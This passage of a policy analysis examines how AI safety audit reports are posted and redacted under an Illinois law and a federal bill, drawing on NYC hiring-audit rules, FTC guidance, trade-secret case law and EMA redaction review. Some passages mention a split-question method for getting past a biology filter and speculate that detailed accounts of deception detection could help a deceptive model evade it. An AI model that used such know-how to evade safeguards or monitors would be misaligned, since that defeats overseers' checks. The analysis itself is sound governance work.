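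Without a definition of "conspicuous", a developer could put the report three clicks deep in a "Legal" menu and argue that it had complied. Nobody has yet tested that argument for AI audits, but courts and agencies have long interpreted similar words in disputes about contracts, advertising and privacy policies.

### What the word means elsewhere

Illinois's commercial code treats a contract term as conspicuous if a reasonable person ought to have noticed it. Courts apply much the same test to websites. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold website users to an arbitration clause because the notice was in tiny gray type and the links were the same gray as the text around them.

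California has a more specific rule for privacy policies. Under section 22577 of its Business and Professions Code, which FindLaw reproduces, a company can post the policy on its home page or on the first significant page after a visitor enters the site, or link to it from either page. A text link qualifies if it includes the word "privacy", is in capital letters at least as large as the surrounding text, or stands out through its type, color or markings. Any other working link also qualifies if a reasonable person would notice it.

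A company breaks this posting rule only if it fails to post the policy within 30 days of being told that it hasn't complied, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). Illinois has no such grace period. A grace period would make sense for a badly placed link, which a developer can fix in minutes, but for a missing audit report it would only add a month's delay.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, looks at whether people notice and understand a disclosure. Its staff guidance, *.com Disclosures* (2013), tells advertisers to place a disclosure close to the claim it qualifies, use plain language and avoid distracting readers from it. A link to a disclosure should take readers straight there, and its label should convey what the disclosure is and why it matters. The FTC's 2023 endorsement guides go further and say that an online disclosure should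 be unavoidable.

These rules mostly concern short texts that a consumer needs before buying something, so only some of them suit a long technical report. No one can make an 80-page report unavoidable, and large type wouldn't help. The rules on links transfer well, since readers would learn much more from a link that includes the words "safety audit" than from one labeled "Resources". California's privacy regulations, reproduced in Prighter's *Privacy Policy*, also require that consumers be able to print the policy as a document, which would be useful for a report that people need to annotate and cite.

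The FTC's advice about placement suits the summary and the list of material deviations. If a developer advertises a model as rigorously tested, it could link to the audit beside that claim. The home page is a less obvious place for a link. A company that only makes AI could easily put one there, but on the front page of a search engine or social network it would reach millions of people with no interest in it. Researchers would probably look on the AI division's site instead. The Act's phrase "its website" doesn't account for developers with more than one.

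### New York's posting rule for hiring tools

The best test of a duty to post audits of algorithms is the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which bars employers from using certain software to score or screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex category. In an example from the city's rules, an employer selects 52 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants. White applicants are the most selected group, so the ratio for Black applicants is 44 divided by 52, or about 0.84. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum.

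Before using the tool, the employer must post the date of the audit, a summary of the results and the date it starts using the tool. The summary must explain the data and give the number of applicants, selection or scoring rates and impact ratios. The employer does not have to post the full audit report. The posting must be "clear and conspicuous" and in the employment section of the employer's website, although a link is enough if the employer clearly labels it as a link to the audit results. The information must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. New York City is more precise than Illinois about where and for how long the information must appear.

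By September 2023, Fleischer-Black had found only five companies' results, with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*). That autumn, 155 Cornell University students looked for audit reports and for the separate notices that employers must give applicants about these tools (*Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues, 2024). They checked 391 employers, drawn at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates.

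The students had an hour of training and searched as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

| | Employers | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
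| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Even the published reports were hard to find. Employers put them in website footers, FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable files, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. Students who failed to find a report had clicked through 19 pages on average. Only 31 percent of the documents that students thought might be audit reports were audit reports. The emails brought 26 replies and two more reports, so a trained searcher could look for half an hour and miss an existing report.

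The reports usually contained tables of rates and ratios with minimal explanation, and Wright and colleagues judged that none explained enough to help applicants decide whether to apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the New York law as a case study and treats communicating highly technical audits as an unsolved problem, which a more visible link would not solve.

### Why a missing report proved nothing

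The study cannot show that 95 percent of the employers in the table broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit, but an applicant has no way of knowing how either company weighs the score.

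An employer with no visible report might therefore have no such tool, or have one that it considers outside the law. It might never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, or have hidden the report where it is hard to find on its site. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

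Some employers had good reason to hide a bad result. The theoretical maximum fine for failing to post was $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Of the 386 ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. This could be because the tools were fair or because employers withheld bad results.

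New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law relied on complaints, which applicants could rarely make because they could not tell who was covered, according to Wright and colleagues. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same group. Three quarters of the state auditors' test calls to report a problem went to the wrong place.

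Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's audit covered the two years to June 2025 and that the city agreed to most of its recommendations. The agency has a new commissioner and a larger budget, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) lists automated hiring tools among the agency's targets. The low counts from 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to compliance today.

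An absent report should be easier to interpret in Illinois. The audit duty depends on computing power and revenue, not on how much weight a manager gives to a score, and outsiders can check the state's list of large frontier developers. But companies often keep the computing power behind a model secret, so outsiders may not know whether an unlisted company belongs on the list. And because the Act sets no date for finishing an audit, a listed company with no report online might be hiding one or still waiting for its auditor.

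### Delivering the report to people

A report on a website reaches only people who look for it. US drinking-water reports provide evidence that delivery matters. Since the late 1990s, water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report, while smaller ones could use less direct methods, such as printing it in a local newspaper.

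Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, compared how violations changed at larger and smaller suppliers, using a sample of 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that, at the suppliers that had to mail their reports, the policy reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

Large and small suppliers also differ in ways other than their mailing duties. If the large ones were already improving faster, perhaps because they could afford better equipment, the comparison would overstate the effect. The result still suggests that putting the information in front of customers can change a supplier's behavior as well as what customers know.

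The closest equivalent in AI would be to email the summary to every business customer and show a notice inside the product. Developers already have their account holders' addresses, so this would cost little. It might have less effect than a water report, because people drink the water every day and local officials answer to them, whereas a missed threat-model review may seem remote to someone who uses a chatbot to write emails. Neither Illinois nor the federal bill requires direct delivery.

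### Features a law could require

The word "conspicuous" leaves a lot to lawyers. A law could instead list features that anyone can check.

| Feature | Illinois | FRONTIER bill | New York hiring law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable web address | No | No | No |
| Link from a specified page | No | No | Yes, the employment section |
| Minimum time online | No | No | Six months after last use |
| Dated archive | No | No | No |
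| Machine-readable text | Only for risk summaries in transparency reports | Only for transparency reports | No |
| Central register of reports | No, only a list of developers | No, only a list of developers | No |

The U.S. House bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set the formats and procedures for publication, so the Under Secretary could add several of these features without further legislation. The Illinois Act has no similar clause.

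Journalists, researchers and customers will link to the report, and a stable web address keeps those links working if the company reorganizes its website.

A link to the audit report on each model's page would reach people when they are deciding whether to use the model, much as New York's rule aims at people looking for a job. But the audit may have ended before the model existed, so the link should give the period the audit covered. Otherwise, readers could wrongly assume that the auditor examined the new model.

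With a dated archive, readers could see whether the same deviation appears year after year, or whether a company has quietly replaced one version of a report with another. Wright and colleagues found that one New York employer had taken down an audit report before their search began. Volunteers had saved a copy, which showed ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool, but nobody could have raised the question without the volunteers' copy. Illinois partly guards against this problem because the Act's freedom-of-information exemption does not cover the state's redacted copy. A member of the public should therefore be able to request that copy even if the developer deletes the report from its website.

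Publishing a report as machine-readable text rather than scanned images makes it easier to search, compare with other reports by computer and read aloud with software. Readers may be able to copy redacted words that are only covered with black boxes, so the developer also has to delete those words from the file.

A public central register would make the biggest difference, because it would show which developers have not published. Wright and colleagues recommend a common repository of consistently formatted reports for New York, and the Federal Audit Clearinghouse already provides one for federal grant recipients. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency will have the list of developers and the redacted reports. It could put them on one page, with the dates on which each developer received and published its report, though it would have to ask developers when they received them.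 Nothing in the Act appears to stop the agency from doing this on its own initiative, and it would take little staff time because there are only a handful of companies to list.

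## What in an audit report is a trade secret?

A developer can publish its audit report on time and where people will see it, but still remove the most important passages. In Illinois, the only commercial reason it can give for removing a passage is that it contains a trade secret. Training methods will often qualify. Missed deadlines and broken promises usually should not, because reading about them does not help a competitor build a better model. Test results and computing figures are harder to classify, and no case over an AI audit report has yet reached the courts.

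### The federal and Illinois definitions

Under federal law (Title 18 of the U.S. Code), information is a trade secret if it is secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has economic value because it is secret. That value can be potential, so a method the company has not used yet may qualify.

Before 2016, federal law defined a trade secret partly by whether the public knew the information. Congress changed the test to whether people who can profit from the information know it. In AI, these are mainly other developers, so a training technique that every leading developer already uses is not a trade secret, even if the public has never heard of it.

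AI researchers often move to competitors, but what they know does not automatically stop being secret. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, facts that an employee has memorized can still be trade secrets if they meet the definition. A developer loses protection for anything it has published, for instance in a model card.

The Illinois AI law does not define "trade secret". A court would probably start with the definition in the state's Trade Secrets Act, although it formally applies only to that Act. That definition, in the Illinois General Assembly's *765 ILCS 1065/2*, is nearly the same as the federal one but does not expressly exclude information that others could readily discover. The difference may be small in practice. The National Law Review describes a case in which a computer-services company in Effingham County, Illinois, claimed its customer lists as trade secrets. The court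 disagreed because anyone could have compiled the names from telephone directories and the internet. For the same reason, a safety score that anyone could reproduce by testing a released model would probably not be a trade secret.

### Nine things an auditor might write down

The table applies the definitions to passages that could appear in an audit report, assuming the developer has kept the information private unless otherwise noted.

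| Passage | What a competitor could do with it | Trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Copy it and skip months of experiments | Yes, unless competitors already know it |
| Computing power used for training | Estimate the developer's costs and efficiency | Often, for an exact and recent figure |
| Design of a safety classifier | Build a similar one | Yes for original technical details, no for the fact that it exists |
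| Test prompts | Use them to test or train its own models | Yes, for a large private collection |
| Test scores | Compare its own model, but copy little | Unsettled |
| Risk thresholds | Very little | No, if the published framework states them |
| Staffing | Recruit named specialists | Possibly for names and skills, rarely for the size of a team |
| Missed deadline | Criticize the developer | No |
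| Finding of non-compliance | Mention it to the developer's customers | Probably not |

An auditor can often avoid a dispute by leaving out detail that readers don't need. To show that the law covers a company, for example, the auditor only has to confirm that the company used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The exact number would help a competitor work out how efficiently the company trains its models, but it would add little to a verdict on compliance.

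A safety classifier is a filter, usually a smaller AI model, that screens requests or answers for dangerous content. Its design can be valuable for the same reason as a training method. But reporting that the company switched the classifier off for a week reveals nothing about how to build one.

A test's prompts are much more useful to a competitor than its scores. Experts may have spent months writing the prompts, and a competitor could reuse them for free. A score does not show a competitor how to improve its own model. Scores are most valuable before a release, when they could reveal how far ahead the developer is. After the release, competitors can run many tests themselves.

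Risk thresholds should rarely be secret, because the Illinois General Assembly requires developers to publish frameworks that describe how they define and assess these thresholds. A developer might describe its approach without giving a number, but learning that a competitor tolerates a 1 percent failure rate does not help anyone build a safeguard that achieves it.

A paragraph about staffing can contain both valuable facts and merely embarrassing ones. A list of specialists and their skills would be useful to a recruiter, while a statement that only three people monitor a system with millions of users would mostly make the company look bad. The Act also requires the auditor to assess whether senior staff have real power over safety, so a developer that removed every passage about staffing would be hiding an assessment lawmakers asked for.

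A missed deadline can involve a real secret. Suppose a team skipped a risk review because it was preparing an unannounced product. The developer could remove the product's name until the launch, but readers should still learn that the team skipped the review.

### What courts have decided about safety records

The most relevant court decisions concern the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and, as a separate category, confidential commercial information.

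In 1979, a consumer group asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for reports of complications from artificial lenses that surgeons implant after removing cataracts. The FDA withheld many of the reports as trade secrets, using a broad definition from a 1939 summary of American law. That definition covers any information a business uses that gives it a chance to gain an advantage over competitors who don't have the information.

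Judge Edwards (1983), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that definition for FOIA in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration*. It would have covered virtually all unpublished safety tests, and the government's lawyer could not name any commercial information outside it. Edwards instead limited trade secrets to plans, formulas, processes and devices used to make a product. Reports of eye complications did not qualify because they had at most a "tangential" connection to making lenses.

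The consumer group still did not get most of the records, because the court agreed that they were confidential commercial information. Releasing them would have given competitors the benefits of expensive testing for free. The same records could have become public under a law that protected only trade secrets.

An Illinois court would not have to follow Edwards, who limited his definition to FOIA. The Illinois Trade Secrets Act is also broader, since it expressly includes non-technical data, financial data and customer lists. An AI developer could argue that unpublished safety results qualify too. It would still have to show that competitors could profit from them. That may be harder than it was for the lens makers, because a score for one company's filter reveals little about how another's will perform.

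The case closest to an AI audit involved aircraft manufacturers. A Defense Department agency had found quality control problems at the helicopter maker Sikorsky and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. In 2004, two Connecticut reporters requested records of those problems, including an audit of an engine plant. When the agency decided to release redacted versions, the companies sued to stop it. They argued that competitors would use the records to discredit them, especially with foreign customers who did not know how strict the department's inspections were.

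Judge Henderson (2010), in *United Technologies Corporation v. United States Department of Defense*, held for the same appeals court that the harm had to come from competitors using proprietary information in their own work. Embarrassment and damage to a company's reputation did not count, and neither did competitors pointing customers to an unfavorable report.

However, the aircraft makers had a better argument about the details. The records identified particular parts and equipment and described the timing and criteria of internal inspections. The court thought competitors might be able to use this to improve their own quality control, and it sent the case back because the agency had not properly explained why such harm was unlikely. An AI developer could cite this part of the decision to protect its test schedules and passing scores. But the aircraft makers hardly argued that the details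 were trade secrets. They called that question irrelevant because they only had to show that the information was confidential, which would not be enough for a developer in Illinois.

Neither court decided whether evidence of wrongdoing can be a trade secret under the current statutory definitions. Those definitions, read literally, might cover it. A finding that a company broke its safety rules has commercial value while it stays secret, because customers may leave if they hear about it and a competitor could profit by telling them.

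The 2010 decision also relied on a requirement of substantial competitive harm that the Supreme Court dropped in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the Court reasoned that companies may need assurances of secrecy before they cooperate with federal programs. Varadarajan (2021) argues that trade-secret law has widened in a similar way, as courts have moved from strict limits on what counts as a secret to a looser analysis of how the company treats the information. A court that followed this trend could be more sympathetic to a developer that had carefully kept a bad finding private.

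But assurances of secrecy matter less in Illinois, where developers must have an audit. The text of the Act is also a strong argument against treating the finding itself as a trade secret. If a developer could remove every material deviation from the published report because disclosing it might lose customers, the duty to publish would achieve very little. Courts usually avoid interpreting one part of a law in a way that makes another part pointless, as the court did in Edwards with a provision on medical devices.

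### Confidential business information in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly lets a developer cite confidential business information as a reason to restrict how the auditor handles documents, but not as a reason to redact the report.

An auditor should be able to see almost everything under strict conditions, while the published report should leave out only what the company really needs to keep secret. For example, an internal email might show that executives argued about a launch that has since taken place. The company could insist that the auditor read the email on its premises. But if the auditor described the argument in the report, the company would need a better reason for removing the description than its usual practice of keeping such matters private.

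Edwards's reasoning supports this reading. He noted that a very broad definition of trade secrets would leave nothing for FOIA's separate category of confidential commercial information. Similarly, if "trade secrets" already covered everything a developer keeps private, Illinois lawmakers would not have needed to add "confidential business information" to the rules for auditors. The state's freedom-of-information law also protects the wider category by name, in an exemption for confidential business information under the Paint Stewardship Act.

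The difference could still be an accident, because lawmakers took much of the redaction clause from a template with no audit duty and wrote the rules for auditors separately. A developer could also point out that the audit clause calls for "appropriate redactions" without referring to the list. That argument seems weak, because the list applies to all documents a developer publishes under the same section.

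A bigger problem is that the developer can impose "confidentiality requirements" on the auditor before there is any report. It might interpret these as barring the auditor from including any confidential business information in the report. The developer would then have no redactions to make or explain. The auditor would still have to include the items listed in the statute, such as material deviations, but could leave out the details that make them understandable. An auditor could avoid this by agreeing in the contract that the confidentiality requirements do not limit the contents of the unredacted report.

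DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes developers as having discretion over redactions, and they do make the first decision, whoever checks it later. But the Act permits only redactions that are "necessary" to protect something on the list. If a paragraph contains one secret number, the developer can remove the number but should leave the rest.

### Security and legal grounds

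The other grounds for redaction do not depend on whether competitors would benefit, so a weakness can be worth hiding even if every competitor has the same one.

**Cybersecurity** covers the developer's own systems. If an auditor found that a former contractor's account still had access to unreleased model weights, the developer could redact where the account is and how to reach it. Once the developer has closed the account, the security reason for redacting those details becomes much weaker.

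**Public safety** is a better ground for withholding dangerous content and ways around a model's safeguards. A test prompt about a pathogen or a description of how to get past a filter might help a criminal. This ground could easily become too broad, since a developer could say that any criticism of a safeguard encourages people to attack it. Keeping a weakness secret can also put people at risk, because a laboratory or hospital that doesn't know a filter is unreliable may not add its own checks.

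National security might justify redacting detailed results on nuclear or cyber weapons, particularly if a government agency helped with the tests. The Act allows redactions to protect US national security even if the government has not classified the information. A developer therefore has to judge the danger itself, often with less information than the government has.

**Legal duties** can justify a redaction if they come from "any federal or State law", such as a privacy law or a court order. A confidentiality agreement with a customer is a contract, not a law, so it should not be enough by itself. European privacy law is not covered either, which could be awkward for a developer if the report names staff in Europe.

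### The federal bill's extra ground

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, allows redaction on the same grounds as Illinois and adds one more, "risk-prevention mechanisms", which it does not define. The term could cover filters, tests, review meetings and even an executive's power to stop a launch, so a developer could try to use it to justify redacting nearly any finding.

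A reasonable argument for the extra ground is that some safeguards become easier to evade when people know how they work, and the other grounds may not clearly cover them. Suppose a developer suspends any account that sends 20 suspicious requests in an hour. A user who knows the limit can stop at 19. The limit is probably not a trade secret, because a competitor could easily choose its own. It may not be a cybersecurity matter either, since the users are not breaking into a computer.

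A developer may also want to hide some safeguards from its own models. Published audit reports could end up in the internet text it uses to train future models, and a detailed account of how the company looks for deception might then help a deceptive model avoid detection. This danger is speculative, but a developer could reasonably want to remove such details before publication.

However, the public-safety ground could already cover both examples. A separate ground would give developers some certainty, and they might describe their safeguards to auditors more freely. But they could also use it to try to remove passages whose publication would endanger nobody.

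The word "protect" could limit what developers may redact. The bill allows redactions that protect a mechanism, and hiding the fact that a review meeting never took place does not protect the meeting. On this reading, the developer could remove the number 20 but not the fact that the system was off for a week. This reading is easier to defend for the reports of independent verification organizations, where redactions must be "reasonably necessary", than for the yearly audit, where the clause does not include those words. Congress could settle the matter by defining this ground for redaction as details that would make a working safeguard easier to evade.

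### A worked example

The following finding is invented. A developer's published framework allows its biology filter to miss no more than 1 percent of dangerous requests. The auditor discovers that the company released a model when the filter was missing 4 percent. The full finding reads:

> The framework allows the biology filter to miss 1 percent of dangerous requests. In the last test before the release on March 3, 2028, it missed 80 of 2,000, or 4 percent. In 62 of those 80 cases, the tester had spread one question over several messages. The head of safety saw the result on March 1 and approved the release, which was a material deviation from the framework. The company then retrained the filter on 40,000 artificial conversations. On April 14, the retrained filter missed 16 of 2,000, or 0.8 percent.

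A narrow redaction removes only the way around the filter and the details of the repair:

> The framework allows the biology filter to miss up to 1 percent of dangerous requests. In the last test before the March 3, 2028 release, it missed 80 of 2,000, or 4 percent. In 62 of those 80 cases, █████ (public safety). The head of safety saw the result on March 1 and approved the release, which was a material deviation from the framework. The company then retrained the filter █████ (trade secret). On April 14, it missed 16 of 2,000, or 0.8 percent.

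An over-redacted version could look like this:

> The framework allows the biology filter to miss █████ of dangerous requests. In the last test before █████, it missed █████. █████. The company then retrained the filter █████. On April 14, █████. This was a material deviation.

| What a reader wants to know | Full | Narrowly redacted | Over-redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious was the failure? | Four times the limit | Four times the limit | Unknown |
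| Did a senior person know? | Yes, two days before the release | Yes, two days before the release | Unknown |
| Did the repair work? | Yes, 42 days after the release | Yes, 42 days after the release | Unknown |
| How did requests get past the filter? | Mostly through split questions | Unknown | Unknown |
| How did the company retrain it? | With 40,000 artificial conversations | Unknown | Unknown |

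The number of tests matters as well as the percentage. A filter that missed one request out of 25 would also have a miss rate of 4 percent, but that could easily be bad luck. A filter with a true miss rate of 1 percent would miss at least one request in about 22 percent of 25-request tests, but it could not plausibly miss 80 out of 2,000 by chance. If the developer published "4 percent" without the counts, readers could not tell these cases apart.

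Both narrow redactions are defensible, though either might be overturned if challenged. The split-question trick might still work occasionally or on other companies' filters. If it no longer works anywhere, publishing it would endanger nobody. The retraining method could save a competitor time, unless competitors already train their filters the same way.

Most of the other redactions should fail in Illinois. Anyone can find the 1 percent limit in the framework, and the release date was already public. The 4 percent result and the executive's approval are embarrassing, but a competitor could not use them to improve its own filter. The developer could not justify these redactions as "confidential business information" because the redaction clause does not include that ground.

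The developer might do better with a public-safety argument for redacting the miss rate, because an attacker who knows that one request in 25 gets through may keep trying. This argument applies more to the current rate of 0.8 percent than to the old one, and attackers can already estimate the current rate by experimenting. Under the federal bill, the developer could add that the test results describe a risk-prevention mechanism. If a court allowed only redactions that protect a safeguard still in use, the developer would probably still have to publish the March result, because it has since replaced that version of the filter.

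## Who checks that redactions are justified?

A developer can redact too much with little risk unless someone who has read the full text can object. In Illinois, the developer decides what to redact and publishes its reasons. The federal FRONTIER bill would let certain officials demand a review of some redactions after publication. The European Union's medicines regulator rules on drug companies' proposed redactions before it publishes anything. METR has given its opinion of Anthropic's redactions but has no power to reverse them.

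| | Who reads the full text | Who can overrule the company |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit reports | The developer, its auditor and the next year's auditor | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| FRONTIER bill, assessments by an IVO | The developer, the IVO, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and, on request, the US attorney general | Probably a court; the Under Secretary rules on disputes, but the bill names no remedy |
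| EU clinical reports on medicines | The company and the regulator | The regulator, before publication |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic and METR | Nobody |

### Illinois: the developer decides

Under section 10(g) of the Illinois Act, the developer must describe and justify its redactions, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A developer that removes three paragraphs might write, "Details of safeguards, removed to protect trade secrets and public safety." That sentence arguably satisfies the duty but gives the attorney general almost nothing to test.

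State officials who want to check redactions gain little by asking the developer for the report. Section 10(d)(4)(B) of the Illinois legislation gives the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general access on request to the report "with redactions", which are allowed on the same grounds as in the public version. The developer has to send them a redacted copy anyway, so the clause seems to add little, except that it may let them challenge a redaction that was necessary at first but no longer is. If a developer removed the description of a security hole in October 2028 and closed the hole in December, the attorney general could request the report again in January and argue that the developer no longer has grounds to withhold the passage.

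Section 15(f) exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, even though the Act gives the state no right to obtain one. The exemption matters only if the state gets a full copy some other way, such as from an employee, a cooperative developer or a lawsuit. It may also be left over from the May 11 version of the bill, which gave officials fuller access. Either way, a developer can't justify withholding the full report by saying that a journalist could then obtain it from the state.

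The attorney general could sometimes use public documents to prove that a redaction was unnecessary. If the developer blacked out a risk threshold that is in its published framework, anyone can show that the threshold was not secret. Proving this is much harder for a test result that appears nowhere else, because outsiders can't tell whether the redaction hides an embarrassing number or a working method for getting past a filter.

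The attorney general's strongest tool is a lawsuit. The Act penalizes a failure to publish "a compliant document", and publishing an over-redacted report arguably counts as such a failure. In an ordinary civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can read sensitive ones in private or let only the lawyers see them. The full report should still exist, because the developer has to keep it. But the attorney general needs some facts to start the case, and the developer would ask the court to dismiss a complaint based only on suspicion about the redactions.

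The Act does not let the attorney general subpoena documents before suing. The state's consumer-fraud law does, if the attorney general suspects deceptive business practices, and section 30 of the Act leaves other laws in place. To use that subpoena power here, the attorney general would probably have to argue that the developer had misled the public, perhaps by describing a removed finding of non-compliance as "technical details". The power might not work against a redaction that is excessive but honestly labeled.

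A court would also have to decide whether the attorney general or the developer has the burden of proof. Normally, the attorney general would have to prove the violation. But a court could treat redaction as an exception to the duty to publish and require the developer to show that its redactions qualify. That would make the attorney general's case much easier, because the developer would have to explain every passage it removed.

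The best check on redactions in Illinois may be the next year's auditor. The audit covers compliance with all of section 10, including the rule that redactions must be necessary, and the developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The 2029 auditor can therefore compare the full 2028 report with the public version. If the auditor finds unnecessary redactions and considers them a material deviation, the 2029 report must include that finding.

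This check comes a year late, and the developer also redacts the 2029 report, so it could try to remove criticism of its earlier redactions. But it would struggle to claim that a sentence such as "Four redactions in last year's report were unnecessary" is a trade secret. A more likely problem is that the auditor never checks the redactions, because the Act doesn't list them among the things the report must discuss.

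### The federal bill: an official can review the full text

In the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary, the U.S. attorney general, and any state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports can object to a redaction in an IVO's assessment of a very large developer. The Under Secretary must then review the redaction within 30 days, may read the unredacted report in private, and must decide whether it fits the grounds in the bill.

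Suppose an IVO delivers a report on November 1 and the developer publishes it on December 1 with the main test results blacked out. If a state attorney general objects on January 10, the Under Secretary must decide by February 9. The attorney general can force a decision but not a particular result. If the Under Secretary objects, the Under Secretary also rules on that objection.

Nobody outside government can start this process, so a researcher who suspects an excessive redaction would have to persuade one of the officials to ask. The IVO can't start it either, although it knows exactly what the developer removed. But it can refer any violation of the bill's verification rules to the US attorney general and to the state attorneys general who have opted in.

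The officials would know far more than their counterparts in Illinois. The Under Secretary would get each full assessment directly from the IVO, and the US attorney general could ask the developer or the IVO for the full text and the supporting material. It is less clear what state attorneys general would see. One clause lets them opt in to receive the IVO's reports, which suggests complete copies, but another requires the developer to send them redacted ones. If they get complete copies, the Illinois attorney general could read a company's full federal assessment but would still have no right to the company's full Illinois audit report.

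Assessments, summaries and supporting materials that reach the Under Secretary under these rules are exempt from federal freedom-of-information requests. The exemption covers redacted versions as well as full ones, so a journalist couldn't use a request to recover a public report that a developer had deleted from its website. It doesn't apply to state public-records laws, which gives developers good reason to insist that states receive only redacted copies.

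The bill doesn't say what happens after the Under Secretary decides that a redaction is too broad. It doesn't provide for an order to restore the passage, a deadline for a corrected version or an appeal procedure. The clause that sets the grounds for redaction is also missing from the list of clauses whose violation leads to a penalty.

A government lawyer could probably get around that omission. The publication clause is on the penalty list and requires a copy of the report "redacted consistent with" the permitted grounds. An over-redacted report would therefore break that clause, and the developer would risk the same daily fines and court orders as for a late report. The developer could answer that Congress left the redaction clause off the list on purpose. It could also argue that it shouldn't be fined for the days before the Under Secretary's decision, when it believed its redactions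 were lawful. Congress could settle most of this with one sentence requiring the developer to publish a corrected report within, say, ten days of the decision.

The dispute procedure doesn't apply to the yearly compliance audit, although the Under Secretary would probably still receive the full report. The penalty is simpler for audits because it covers any violation of the section that contains the audit rules. The bill lets the Under Secretary write procedures for redactions in both kinds of report, so a regulation could perhaps extend the dispute procedure to audits.

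### Medicines: the regulator decides before publication

The European Medicines Agency evaluates drugs for the EU. Under its Policy 0070, which it began to apply in 2016, it also publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. These reports describe how the company tested the drug on people and what the results were. The company proposes redactions to protect commercially confidential information, and the agency accepts or rejects each one before it publishes the reports on its website.

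For each proposed redaction, the company fills in a row of a table with the text it wants to remove, the part of the policy it relies on and its justification. The European Medicines Agency adds its assessment in the last two columns. According to LexBlog, the company then has seven days to agree in writing to the agency's conclusions and apply the redactions.

The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the first year.

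| | Published | With proposed commercial redactions | With accepted commercial redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 54 | 28 | 19 |
| Documents | 3,279 | 145 | 48 |

The companies proposed 454 commercial redactions in those 145 documents. The agency accepted 109, or 24 percent, and rejected 345, sometimes for more than one reason. In 216 cases the company had not justified the redaction well enough. In 172, half of all the rejections, the information was already public, which the companies had apparently not checked. Other common reasons were that the information had no innovative feature (61 cases) and that publishing it was in the public interest (57).

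The accepted redactions mostly covered details a competitor could use. The largest group, 39 cases, concerned the exact composition of a product. Others covered laboratory methods, plans for future development and contracts with suppliers.

The figures show that companies often claim secrecy for information that fails a fairly generous test. The agency protects any non-public information whose release may harm a company's legitimate economic interests, a definition closer to confidential business information than to trade secrets. It still rejected most of the claims, so who applies a definition may matter as much as how broad it is. The 76 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for redactions that no one checks. A company that expects the agency to cut its list may ask for more than it needs, but a company that faces no review might remove even more.

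After the review, commercial redactions affected only 134 of more than 1.3 million published pages. Readers would overestimate how complete the reports were from that number alone, because companies also removed patients' personal data. In half of the applications, they blacked out every case narrative (the account of what happened to an individual patient). AI audit reports will contain much less personal data.

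The agency didn't say how many staff were involved, but it plainly had too few. It aimed to publish within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on a drug, but missed that target because of limited resources. When it started work in July 2016, its first cases were drugs on which its scientific committee had given an opinion in September 2015. Companies caused some of the delay. The agency sent back 14 of the 54 initial packages, most often because the company had misnamed the files, and 19 of the final packages, mainly because redactions of personal data were missing or faulty. It published one redaction that a company hadn't locked, so readers could see the text beneath it. A member of the public noticed the next day, and the agency took the documents down within hours.

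The policy was also easy to cut when money and staff ran short. Brexit forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam, and the agency reduced publication from the second half of 2018 to free up resources for the move. Citeline's *EMA To Restart Landmark Clinical Trial Transparency Policy In September* reports that the agency had suspended publication except for Covid-19 treatments and vaccines. The relaunch applied to drugs on which the agency's committee gave its opinion from September 2023 onward, according to Mondaq.

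Companies seem to have learned what the agency would accept. In slides on the Covid-19 products, Quigley, who works at the agency, counted 46 applications published in 2022. Companies had proposed commercial redactions in seven of them, about 15 percent, compared with 52 percent in the first year, and the agency accepted redactions in three. Covid-19 products also attracted unusual public attention, which may have made companies more careful, so experience with the policy may not explain the whole drop.

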